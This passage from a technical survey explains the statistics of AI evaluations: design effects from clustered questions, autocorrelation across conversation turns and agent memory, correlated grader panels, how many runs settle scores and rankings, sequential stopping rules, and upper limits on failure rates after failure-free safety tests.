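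The textbook formula predicted too small a factor because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The 100-template design used 40 of the 85 available at one difficulty level and 30 of the 40 at another. Samples that take so much of a pool vary less from one to the next, which made the baseline standard deviation unusually small. When Qiu allowed for this, the predicted factor was 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the data, and individual predictions ranged from 13% too low to 16% too high.

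Developers publish task-by-task results for SWE-bench Verified, so the earlier data already exist. Its 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories, and results on tasks from the same repository are only weakly correlated, at about 0.04. Even so, a score on 40 tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points when Qiu drew them at random from the whole suite, and 9.0 points when 20 came from each of two repositories. The two-repository sample was about as precise as 26 random tasks. Using ten public submissions, Qiu predicted the typical increase in spread for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Predictions from three submissions were nearly as accurate.

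Choosing repositories at random also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because it made small repositories as likely to be chosen as large ones.

### A suite built from 118 rules

The groups are larger still in *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 6,690 multiple-choice questions about which repair or inspection fits a fault in industrial equipment. A program generated the questions from 118 rules written by experts. The analysis of dependence covers 5,180 of the questions, about 45 per rule. De Silva and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.896 between questions from the same rule, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. For a model that scores 75%, the 95% interval widens from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

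Other results in the same paper suggest that this correction is too large. If the correlation were 0.896, a model would get nearly everything right on most rules and nearly everything wrong on the rest, and its scores on individual rules would have a standard deviation of about 41 points. The observed standard deviation was 22 points, and only 7% of the rule scores were exactly 0% or 100%. When De Silva and colleagues calculated intervals directly from the rule scores, they averaged ±4.1 points, compared with ±1.3 when the questions were treated as independent. This threefold widening implies a design effect of about 10 and a correlation of about 0.2. The 0.896 may be the reliability of a rule's average over all its questions, which would be about 0.9 if single questions had a correlation of 0.2.

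Even the smaller correction affects the ranking. The top two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by one measure, were less than a point apart. A paired test on the top two gave a p-value of 0.15 with questions as the unit and 0.51 with rules as the unit. When De Silva and colleagues compared the four leading models rule by rule, none was significantly better than another.

### Turns of one conversation

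Fresh runs of a prompt should not be autocorrelated, but successive turns of a conversation usually are, because each reply depends on what came before. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured this autocorrelation in 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four AI assistants. The conversations contained 11,639 turn pairs, each a user's message and the reply. Schessl computed 66 metrics for every turn pair and tested whether they were associated with three labels. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the labels, one of which marked replies as manipulative.

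The average correlation between a metric's values on consecutive turns ranged from 0.057 to 0.928. It was lowest for metrics that track how far the text's meaning moved between turns, and highest for running totals, which carry every earlier value forward. It reached 0.910 for averages over the latest 20 turns, because consecutive averages share 19 turns.

Schessl converts these correlations into effective sample sizes with the formula for a first-order autoregressive chain, n(1−ρ)/(1+ρ). In a worked example, a conversation has 200 turns and a metric has an autocorrelation of 0.8, which gives 200 × 0.2/1.8, or about 22 effective turns. If the metric's correlation with a label is 0.15, a test that treats all 200 turns as independent gives p = 0.034, which most researchers would call significant. With 22 effective turns, the same correlation gives p = 0.51.

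This correction is too severe for many labels. The formula applies to the mean of one sequence, whereas a correlation depends on the average product of two sequences, the metric and the label. If the two are unrelated, the autocorrelation of their products is the metric's autocorrelation multiplied by the label's. If the label's autocorrelation is 0.5 and also fades as in a first-order chain, the products have an autocorrelation of 0.4, and the 200 turns count as about 86 independent turns. If the labels are random and independent from turn to turn, all 200 turns count, and an ordinary test would have its intended false positive rate of 5%, not the roughly 70% that Schessl claims for such labels.

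For running totals, the formula can also err in the other direction. It assumes that correlation fades by the same factor at every step, but correlation in a running total may last much longer. Schessl acknowledges this and adds a second test, which resamples whole conversations. An association counts as robust only if it passes both tests.

Of 81 associations that looked significant when Schessl treated all turns as independent, 47 remained significant after correction for dependence and 34 (42%) did not. Some of those 34 may be real associations that the first formula rejected too readily. Schessl also checked an earlier analysis of 152 conversations against 50 held-out ones. Of the 44 robust associations, 25 (57%) replicated, compared with 9 of the 30 (30%) that had passed only the ordinary test. This supports correcting for dependence, although stronger associations are more likely to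 survive a strict test and also more likely to replicate.

A highly autocorrelated metric can still be useful. When Schessl smoothed the strongest single metric over successive turns, its correlation with the manipulation label rose from 0.08 to 0.16. Its autocorrelation also rose, from 0.06 to 0.70, which reduced the effective sample size from 10,394 to 2,033. The interval for the smoothed metric's correlation with the label, corrected for autocorrelation, was 0.118 to 0.202. This was more than twice as wide as the uncorrected interval but well above zero.

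Schessl is a single independent researcher, and the 42% comes from one set of metrics and five users. But the underlying mistake is common. Schessl surveyed about 30 papers that reported statistics on conversation turns, and 26 of them did not account for dependence over time.

### Resampling whole groups

The second test uses a *bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result might vary by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For these conversations it works as follows:

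1. Draw 202 conversations at random from the 202 available, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep every turn of each chosen conversation, in its original order.
3. Recalculate the correlation between the metric and the label.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and see how widely the results vary.

The researcher resamples whole conversations because resampling individual turns would break up the sequences and hide the dependence between turns. This preserves any autocorrelation in the labels without requiring an assumption about how quickly it fades. When questions share a passage or template, the researcher can resample whole groups of questions in the same way. Miller's clustered formula serves the same purpose without resampling.

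Both methods need many groups. Qiu found that resampling whole templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. For SWE-bench Verified, the intervals contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 53% with two and never with one. If all the tasks come from one repository, every resample contains only that repository, so the bootstrap can't show how much repositories differ. Qiu got better results by multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of a design effect estimated from other data. In the designs with few sources, these intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

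The same problem limits what Schessl's data can show about people in general. The 202 conversations came from only five users, and conversations with one user may share topics and habits of speech. Resampling conversations treats them as independent, but resampling users would leave only five groups to draw from.

### Agents that keep a memory

Most agent evaluations start each task afresh, and the results then look nearly independent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, put agents' failures on retail and financial tasks in chronological order. Across 19 combinations of agent and condition, the correlation between consecutive results was at most 0.055. The design effect was at most 1.15, which widens a confidence interval by 7%.

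If an agent keeps a memory between tasks, a mistake it stores early can affect many later results. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a coding agent works through all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in one fixed order, keeping its memory between tasks, with four runs per configuration. The four runs are independent if each starts with the same memory, but the 2,000 task results may not be. The average of the four runs also doesn't measure how well the agent would do if the tasks came in a different order.

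Task order can affect an agent's score more than the randomness in the model's answers. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports scores for agents with memory on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated text environment. Task order produced a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the model's random sampling produced 1.1. Order therefore contributed more than twice as much variance, and repeating one order would miss most of the variation. The experiment used only five random seeds, so both figures are rough. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) reports results for three task orders on six suites. The best memory setting for one set of web tasks changed with the order, although the winning settings were less than 0.6 points apart.

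An ordinary set of questions can become a sequence if the evaluator doesn't clear the conversation between questions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which 299 questions built up about 200 kilobytes of text. The results showed measurable dependence, which grew with the amount of text retained. When tasks are linked by design, the evaluator can treat each linked series as a group. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) does this by resampling whole series.

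### Auditors that choose the next test

An automated auditor may use a model's earlier answers to decide what to ask next. In *CART* (2026), this approach finds more failures than replaying a fixed list of prompts. But the share of failures among the auditor's prompts doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the auditor looks for weak spots. This is a bias, so an effective sample size can't correct it.

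*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test the hypothesis that a model meets a required success rate on every sufficiently large category of requests. The auditor may choose any category based on earlier results, but must then draw a request from it at random. Evidence against the hypothesis accumulates like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the model will fail.

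Suppose the required success rate is 90%, and the auditor bets as if the true rate were 70%. Starting with $1, the auditor multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3 after each failure and by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 after each success. If the model succeeds exactly 90% of the time, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so the auditor gains nothing on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, whichever categories the auditor picks and whenever the audit stops. Three failures in a row from the start bring the stake to $27, which is enough to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the model meets the required rate.

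If the stake stays low, the auditor may have been testing the wrong categories. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that passing an audit can certify the model only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failing category whenever one exists.

### Panels of graders

Repeated ratings by one grader tend to contain the same mistakes, so some evaluators use several models as graders and take a majority vote. The vote corrects a mistake only if most of the graders avoid it.

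Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The effective sample size formula for repeated runs applies here with graders in place of runs:

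9 / ( 1 + 8 × 0.391 ) ≈ 2.2

Additional graders could raise this only to 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar data sets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature barely affected the effective number of votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.

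When Kohli looked only at the 179 sentence pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth just 2.7 independent votes. Some of the shared errors in the full set could still come from pairs on which people also disagree.

A panel with a small effective number can still be accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of graders that picked the better answer in each of the same 400 pairs. Ten graders built from five small open-weight models were equivalent to 3.75 independent graders, and their majority was right 60% of the time. Three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were equivalent to only 1.4 because their errors had a correlation of 0.56, yet their majority was right 93% of the time. The effective number measures how much the graders' errors overlap, and the frontier models made few errors.

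The overlap matters when an evaluator counts each vote as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the ten small graders significantly favoured the better answers. In one category of questions, a test that counted all 1,000 votes separately found a significant preference in 79% of the sets, while a test that combined the votes on each pair into one observation found one in 52%. In 28% of the sets, only the test on separate votes was significant. The gap was 2% or less for mathematics and for following precise instructions, so the size of the problem depends on the questions as well as the graders.

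### Causes and new suites

A correlation within groups shows that the grouping matters, but differences other than a shared source can also produce it. Qiu sorted the problems in MATH-500, which have no recorded templates, into 35 groups by subject and difficulty, then simulated evaluations that each used all the problems from 12 groups. Based on the design effect, the standard deviation should have been 3.1 times as large as in the comparison design, and it was 2.9 times as large. The extra variation came from the changing mix of subjects and difficulty levels, so it isn't evidence that the problems share sources. When Qiu kept the mix the same in every evaluation, ordinary intervals contained the true score 99% of the time.

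Task difficulty also explains much of the correlation within SWE-bench repositories. After Qiu adjusted for how often other submissions solved each task, the typical correlation fell from 0.034 to 0.012.

The cause is less clear for graders. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each pair, measured by how the small models did on it, the correlation between the frontier models' errors hardly changed on one data set and fell slightly on another. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. The three models may share training data or methods, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

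An experiment that replaces one model with another gives stronger evidence. When Bhardwaj and colleagues had one copy of a model hand its work to a second copy, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second step weakened the association between the two agents' failures. However, the replacement models also differed in ability, and a bad handover can make the second agent fail whichever model it uses.

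The dependence also varies between models on the same suite. Across 129 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that the correlation within repositories mostly lay between 0.007 and 0.073. With 20 tasks per repository, the lower value widens an interval by 6% and the higher by 55%. Earlier submissions are therefore a good guide to the correlation for a typical new system but can be quite wrong for a particular one. For a new suite with no earlier results, Qiu recommends a pilot with several questions from each of at least 15 sources, because predictions from smaller pilots were much less reliable.

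## Studies of when scores and rankings settle

Researchers can find out how many runs are enough by collecting far more than usual, then drawing subsets of increasing size until the result stops changing. Recommendations from these studies range from three runs per prompt to more than 80. Much of the difference comes from which result has to be stable: the verdict on one prompt, a failure rate or the ranking of models.

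### Verdicts, rates and rankings

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how consistently models refuse harmful requests. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, five times at each of four temperatures. A grader model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the majority label of all 20 on 92.5% of prompts. The majority of three answers matched it on 95.1%, and the majority of ten on 97.8%. Larsen also compared answers with the majority label of the five given at the same temperature. One answer matched on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 but on 90.3% at temperature 1, where the majority of three matched on 94.8%.

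Few runs are enough here because most prompts get one label far more often than any other. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, one run gives the usual label 95% of the time and the majority of three gives it 99.3% of the time. But a prompt can have a settled label and still have a high failure rate. If a model refuses a prompt 80% of the time, its usual label is "refusal", yet someone who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting at least partial compliance.

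Failure rates need more runs. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran safety prompts on four models up to 100 times each and found that the estimated rates levelled off after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. The standard error keeps falling as 1/√n, so this range is not a threshold, and the curve looks flat only because the error falls fastest at the start. For a prompt with a failure rate of 5.5%, the average in Broadwater's calibration test at temperature zero, the standard error is 5.1 percentage points after 20 runs, 3.2 after 50 and 2.3 after 100.

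*Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) has the same problem. Its researchers had a model rate one image 5,000 times and confirmed that the spread of the average rating over n runs fell roughly as 1/√n. They judged 50 runs sufficient because the curve's slope was very small by then, although 200 runs would still have halved the error.

Rankings can take even longer to settle. *Don't Pass@k* ranked 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 runs of every question. It defines *convergence@n* as the smallest number of runs at which the ranking matches the 80-run ranking and stays the same from then on. Across 100,000 resamples, the mean was 27.1 runs on the BrUMO 2025 problems and 44.2 on HMMT 2025. On AIME 2025, the ranking did not settle within 80 runs in some resamples. With 20 models, the paper reports no convergence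 on any of the four sets.

A full ranking settles only when the order of its two closest models does, which never happens if they are exactly equal. Adding models tends to produce closer pairs. In one simulation with 30 questions, two models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 runs of each question, they came out in the right order 83.7% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 199 runs.

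Convergence@n is strict because one swapped pair counts as failure. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is less strict. In the same study it averaged above 0.90 after ten runs, so typically fewer than three of the 55 pairs were out of order. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses models in place of people to compare ways of explaining AI decisions, also counts pairs. Its resamples preserved 93.4% of pairwise orderings with 100 evaluation units and 96.7% with 300.

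If a model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, three runs almost always give the right label. Estimating the failure rate to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 460 runs. To distinguish this model from one that fails on the prompt 6% of the time, an evaluator needs about 4,000 runs of each for the one-point gap to equal even 1.96 standard errors.

### Agreement with one's own larger sample

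These studies treat their full sample as the truth, although it has its own error and contains the smaller samples they compare with it. If someone draws n of N runs without replacement, the gap between their average and the full-sample average is typically √(1 − n/N) times the real error of the n-run average. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of how often AI search engines mention particular brands, warns of this effect in its own analysis of ten runs. With nine of the ten, the apparent error is 32% of the real one.

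The effect is large for Larsen's single-temperature results, which use a reference of only five runs. If a model were equally likely to refuse or comply with a prompt, the majority of three runs would match the majority of five runs that include those three 81% of the time, but would match the majority of five fresh runs only half the time. Larsen notes that agreement reaches 100% "by construction" when the subset is the full sample, but the bias towards agreement is already large with three of the five runs.

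*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) drew random subsets from a suite of 899 questions and compared the order of the top ten models on each subset with their order on the full suite. The average τ was 0.89 with half the questions and 0.97 with 90% of them, but every subset was part of the full suite, and at 90% the two rankings shared nearly all their data. The paper cautions that the suite cannot resolve gaps below about 2 points.

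*Don't Pass@k* partly avoids the problem by drawing runs with replacement. A resample of 80 runs leaves out about 37% of the originals and repeats others, so it can end with a different ranking. The AIME 2025 resamples whose rankings failed to settle are therefore evidence that 80 new runs might also produce a different ranking.

An independent repeat is a better test of whether a score has settled. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested four reasoning models on three suites with 64 runs per question, then repeated everything with identical settings. The two scores for each model and suite differed by 0.0 to 1.4 points. Scores from 32 runs were generally about 1 point from the 64-run score, and more than 75% of the deviations for scores from fewer than 64 runs were larger than the gap between the repeats. That comparison is strict, because each gap came from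 a single pair of scores and four of the 12 gaps happened to be 0.0.

### Flat averages and missing failures

A running average can also be flat because nothing rare has happened yet. If a model fails once in 1,000 runs on average, 50 runs will contain no failures 95% of the time. The estimated failure rate then stays at zero, just as a Markov chain can appear to have converged when it has never reached a second peak. Runs with no failures can only give an upper limit on the failure rate, and after 50 runs that limit is still far above 1 in 1,000.

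Zhu and colleagues' scores reached another misleading plateau when they repeated each question with one fixed *seed*, the number that starts a random-number generator. More than 70% of the suite scores stopped changing by the eighth repeat because reusing the seed reproduced the same random draws. But changing the seed moved the scores by much more than the gap between two full evaluations.

Broadwater reports that failure rates rose with the number of runs before levelling off, and concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. But the share of runs that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate at any number of runs. If the true rate is 5%, three runs usually give 0% and occasionally 33%, but the average over many such tests is still 5%. The chance of seeing at least one failure does rise, from 14% with three runs to more than 99% with 100. In a companion paper,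 *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Broadwater says more cautiously that the estimates shift as runs accumulate and that shallow testing may mischaracterise the risk.

### Scores that are biased with few runs

A score that depends nonlinearly on the success rate can be biased when there are few runs, unlike an average. Suppose a model solves a question half the time and an evaluator wants the chance that it succeeds twice in a row, which is 0.25. Squaring the observed success rate from n runs gives 0.25 + 0.25/n on average, or 0.30 with five runs. Averaging over more questions would not remove this bias.

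Correlations have a bias in the other direction. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, measured how closely models' associations with abstract words match people's. They ran Gemma 3 4B 100 times on 293 words. Its correlation with the human data averaged 0.309 in random subsets of ten runs and was 0.322 with all 100. Random variation between runs blurs the differences between words, which multiplies the correlation by

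√( D / (D + L/R) )

Here D is the variance of the model's true tendencies across words, L is the variance of a single run, and R is the number of runs. If L and D are equal, the factor is 0.953 with 10 runs and 0.995 with 100, which closely matches the observed rise.

Chlapanis and colleagues argue that ten runs still rank models correctly because the bias is about the same for every model. But they tested only one model, and in the formula, the bias depends on each model's consistency. With ten runs, a model whose L is three times D would lose 12% of its correlation, while one whose L is a third of D would lose less than 2%.

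The same kind of bias may explain part of a result about agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question from GAIA, a suite of tasks that may require tools, and FRAMES, which requires combining several documents. They report that the intraclass correlation (the correlation between two runs of one question) settles after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks but needs at least 32 on complex reasoning. Their printed formula uses the variance of the question averages as D, but that variance is D + L/R. If the true correlation is 0.3, close to their figure for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA tasks, the formula gives 0.356 with eight runs and 0.315 with 32. If the true correlation is 0.7, it gives 0.711 with eight runs. Less consistent agents would therefore seem to need more runs even if random error were no larger.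 Subtracting an estimate of L/R from the variance of the averages corrects D.

### Stopping at a chosen precision

Flegal and colleagues recommend a rule called *fixed-width stopping* for Markov chains. The researcher calculates the half-width of a confidence interval as the chain grows, and stops once the half-width is below a chosen tolerance and the chain has reached a minimum length.

The minimum number of runs keeps the evaluator from stopping too early when the estimated standard error is too small by chance. If a model succeeds on a prompt 90% of the time, there is a 59% chance that its first five runs all succeed. The estimated standard error is then zero, and without a minimum the evaluator would stop and report 100%.

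Flegal and colleagues tested the rule 1,000 times on a problem with known answers. They set a minimum of 400 steps and a tolerance of 0.04, and lengthened the chain by 10% whenever the interval was still too wide. The final estimates were within 0.04 of the truth in all runs for one quantity and in 96% of runs for the other.

*Relative fixed-width stopping rules for Markov chain Monte Carlo simulations* (2013) compares three kinds of tolerance:

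- An absolute tolerance, such as 1 percentage point, works for a score of 60% but is useless for a failure rate of 0.5%.
- A tolerance relative to the estimate suits rare failures but is expensive. Estimating a rate to within a fifth of its own value, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 independent runs at a rate of 5% and 19,000 at 0.5%.
- A tolerance relative to the standard deviation of the draws lets one number serve many quantities at once, which is why *A practical sequential stopping rule for high-dimensional MCMC* (2014) recommends it for large statistical models. With independent runs it amounts to a fixed sample size. A half-width of a tenth of a standard deviation always takes 385 runs.

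Evaluation researchers have proposed similar rules. *Don't Pass@k* suggests adding runs until each interval reaches a preset width, and Broadwater suggests stopping once a failure rate is stable to within a tolerance. Under the classical guarantee, the interval's coverage approaches 95% as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, so coverage in a short evaluation may differ from 95%.

### Looking at the results before stopping

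Stopping an evaluation because the result looks good is more harmful than stopping because the result is precise. Suppose two models are equally capable, and an evaluator checks after every batch of runs whether the difference in their scores is significant at the 5% level. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance of declaring a winner at some point is about 19%. With no limit on the number of checks, it approaches 100%.

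This habit, called *optional stopping*, also distorts the score. Suppose a model solves a question half the time, and an evaluator stops if the first run succeeds but otherwise runs the question once more and averages the two results. The reported score will then be 62.5% on average, instead of 50%.

A *confidence sequence* lets an evaluator check after every run. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) defines it as a series of intervals with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the true value, so the evaluator can stop at any point, for any reason.

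One way to build such a sequence extends the bet that Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use for audits. Suppose an evaluator runs one prompt repeatedly and wants to know its failure rate. For every candidate rate m, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that m is wrong. After s failures in n runs, the gambler estimates the chance that the next run fails as (s + 1)/(n + 2). A failure multiplies the stake by this estimate divided by m. A success multiplies it by one minus the estimate, divided by 1 − m. As in the audits, if m is the true rate, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Multiplying the steps together gives

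stake = 1 / [ (n + 1) × the probability of exactly s failures in n runs at rate m ]

The confidence sequence consists of every rate whose stake is below $20.

Suppose an evaluator is testing whether the failure rate exceeds 10% and sees nine failures in the first 30 runs. If the rate were 10%, the probability of exactly nine failures would be 0.00157. Multiplying by 31 gives 0.0485, so the stake is $20.60. Lower rates fit the data even worse, so the evaluator can stop and conclude that the rate is above 10%, however many times they have looked. With eight failures, the stake would have been $5.60 and testing would have continued.

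This freedom requires more runs. At a failure rate of 20%, an ordinary 95% interval is 10 points wide after about 250 runs, but this confidence sequence takes about 810 to reach that width. Planning a few checks in advance requires fewer runs. With four planned checks, an evaluator can allow each a 1.25% chance of error, which raises the usual multiplier from 1.96 to 2.50 and the number of runs needed for a given width by 62%.

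The probabilities attached to the Bayesian intervals in *Don't Pass@k* depend only on the prior and the recorded results, so the reason for stopping doesn't change them. But unlike a confidence sequence, these intervals aren't guaranteed to contain the true rate 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

### Always-valid methods for language models

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to labels. Its method certifies that an answer is the one a model gives most often, not that it is correct, and controls the chance of false certification whenever sampling stops. When there are only two labels, the betting rule above can also certify the more frequent one, and eight identical verdicts in a row are enough. Larsen's standard needs only three runs because it accepts the wrong label on about 5% of prompts. Three flips of a fair coin give identical results a quarter of the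 time.

*CELEUS* (2026) estimates a model's error rate from a large pool of questions and stops when the interval around its estimate is 5 points wide. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, uses the same results to group the questions and to calculate the interval. In simulations designed to expose the problem with this, Cer-Eval's interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time when it stopped, instead of the intended 5%, while CELEUS's interval missed it 2.1% of the time.

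CELEUS also reduces the amount of grading. A small model predicts the score of each ungraded answer, and the method concentrates grading on the answers whose predictions are least certain, using weights to correct for the uneven selection. On the multiple-choice suite MMLU, it needed a median of 3,242 graded answers, compared with 8,144 for a standard always-valid method that chose questions at random. It doesn't reduce the number of answers the model under test must produce, because that model must first answer all 115,700 questions in the pool. According to the paper, the method's single best estimate may be biased when the stopping time depends on the data, although the interval remains valid.

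CELEUS adds a margin to its interval to cover the wider population of questions, and this margin depends only on the size of the pool. It is about 0.4 points on either side for MMLU but would be 4.9 points for a suite of 899 questions. With fewer than about 3,500 questions, no amount of grading could make the interval as narrow as 5 points.

Hsu and Shekhar use earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask a new one. On some data sets, choosing questions at random narrowed the interval faster than their adaptive rules did. The adaptive rules slow down when predictions are poor or when they concentrate too heavily on a few questions.

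## What small and zero failure counts can support

Many safety evaluations end with no failures. Evaluators don't know the true failure rate, so they put the observed rate into the standard error formula. When the observed rate is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, whether the model passed ten runs or ten million.

### The exact upper limit and the rule of three

A clean result still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n runs succeed is (1−p)ⁿ. A model that fails 1% of the time would get through 520 runs without a failure only 0.5% of the time. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%:

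(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Finding no failures in 520 independent prompts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. With no failures in 2,100 independent prompts, the upper limit falls to 0.14%.

Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1−p is close to −p, so

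upper limit ≈ 3/n

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur credits this *rule of three* to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. Halving the limit takes twice as many failure-free runs, whereas halving a standard error takes four times as many.

The same reasoning works when there are a few failures. The exact 95% interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, starts at the failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many failures as the evaluator saw. It ends at the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. For four failures in 328 prompts, the interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. With no failures in 520 prompts, the upper limit is 0.71%, compared with 0.57% for the one-sided version, so an evaluator should state which version a limit comes from.

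### Intervals for small suites

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often common intervals contain the true value when a suite is small. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 sets of results at each suite size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval also fell short of 95%. In a real suite of 20 tool-use questions, some ordinary intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

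The 92.5% is an average over all success rates, and the ordinary interval does much worse on rare failures. If a model fails 1% of the time, 100 runs contain no failure 37% of the time. In those cases the interval has zero width at zero and misses the true rate, so the ordinary "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The *Wilson interval* includes every candidate failure rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. The interval therefore doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no failures. The other replacement is a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally plausible before the test. For no failures in 520 prompts, the upper limit is 0.73% for the Wilson interval and 0.71% for the Bayesian one, so the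 choice between them and the exact interval makes little difference here.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer both to the exact interval, which is usually wider than it needs to be. The extra width seems a minor drawback for a safety claim, because the exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The simulation also favours the Bayesian interval, because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian interval still generally did at least as well as the ordinary one.

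When questions came in related groups, Miller's clustered standard error also gave poor coverage in small suites. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. Bowyer and colleagues accept ordinary intervals for suites with thousands of questions, but decline to name an exact size at which those intervals become safe.

### How far a clean result shifts belief

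Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind by comparing two possible failure rates, one half the other. An upper limit doesn't show this. Suppose a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, and both seem equally likely at first. The chance of no failures on 520 prompts is 0.99⁵²⁰ at the higher rate and 0.995⁵²⁰ at the lower. Dividing the first by the second gives a *likelihood ratio* of 0.073. Multiplying the odds of the higher rate by this ratio lowers its probability from 50% to 7%.

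The table repeats the calculation for rarer failures, always with 520 prompts and a starting probability of 50%.

| Possible failure rates | Probability of the higher rate after no failures | Probability of the higher rate after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

A clean result is stronger evidence of a low failure rate the more failures were expected, and it is almost no evidence if failures would have been rare anyway. Kaur compares a failure rate p with a rate half as large, and derives the value of p at which a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence. Over n prompts, a clean result shifts the log odds by about np/2 towards the lower rate, and one failure shifts them by about ln 2 − np/2 towards the higher rate. These shifts are equal when np is ln 2, or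 about 0.69. For 520 prompts, that is a rate of 0.13%, above which the clean result is the stronger evidence.

A clean result would not cancel out an observed failure at those rates. Once the higher rate passes about 0.27%, a single failure in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate. A model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures, so seeing only one lowers the probability of that rate to 13%. Kaur's finding that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence in this case therefore compares two results that both favour the lower rate. The two results favour different rates, with the clean result as the stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. A reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of clean runs can rule out.

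The size of the shift the evaluator needs depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds. A run with no failures must then cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

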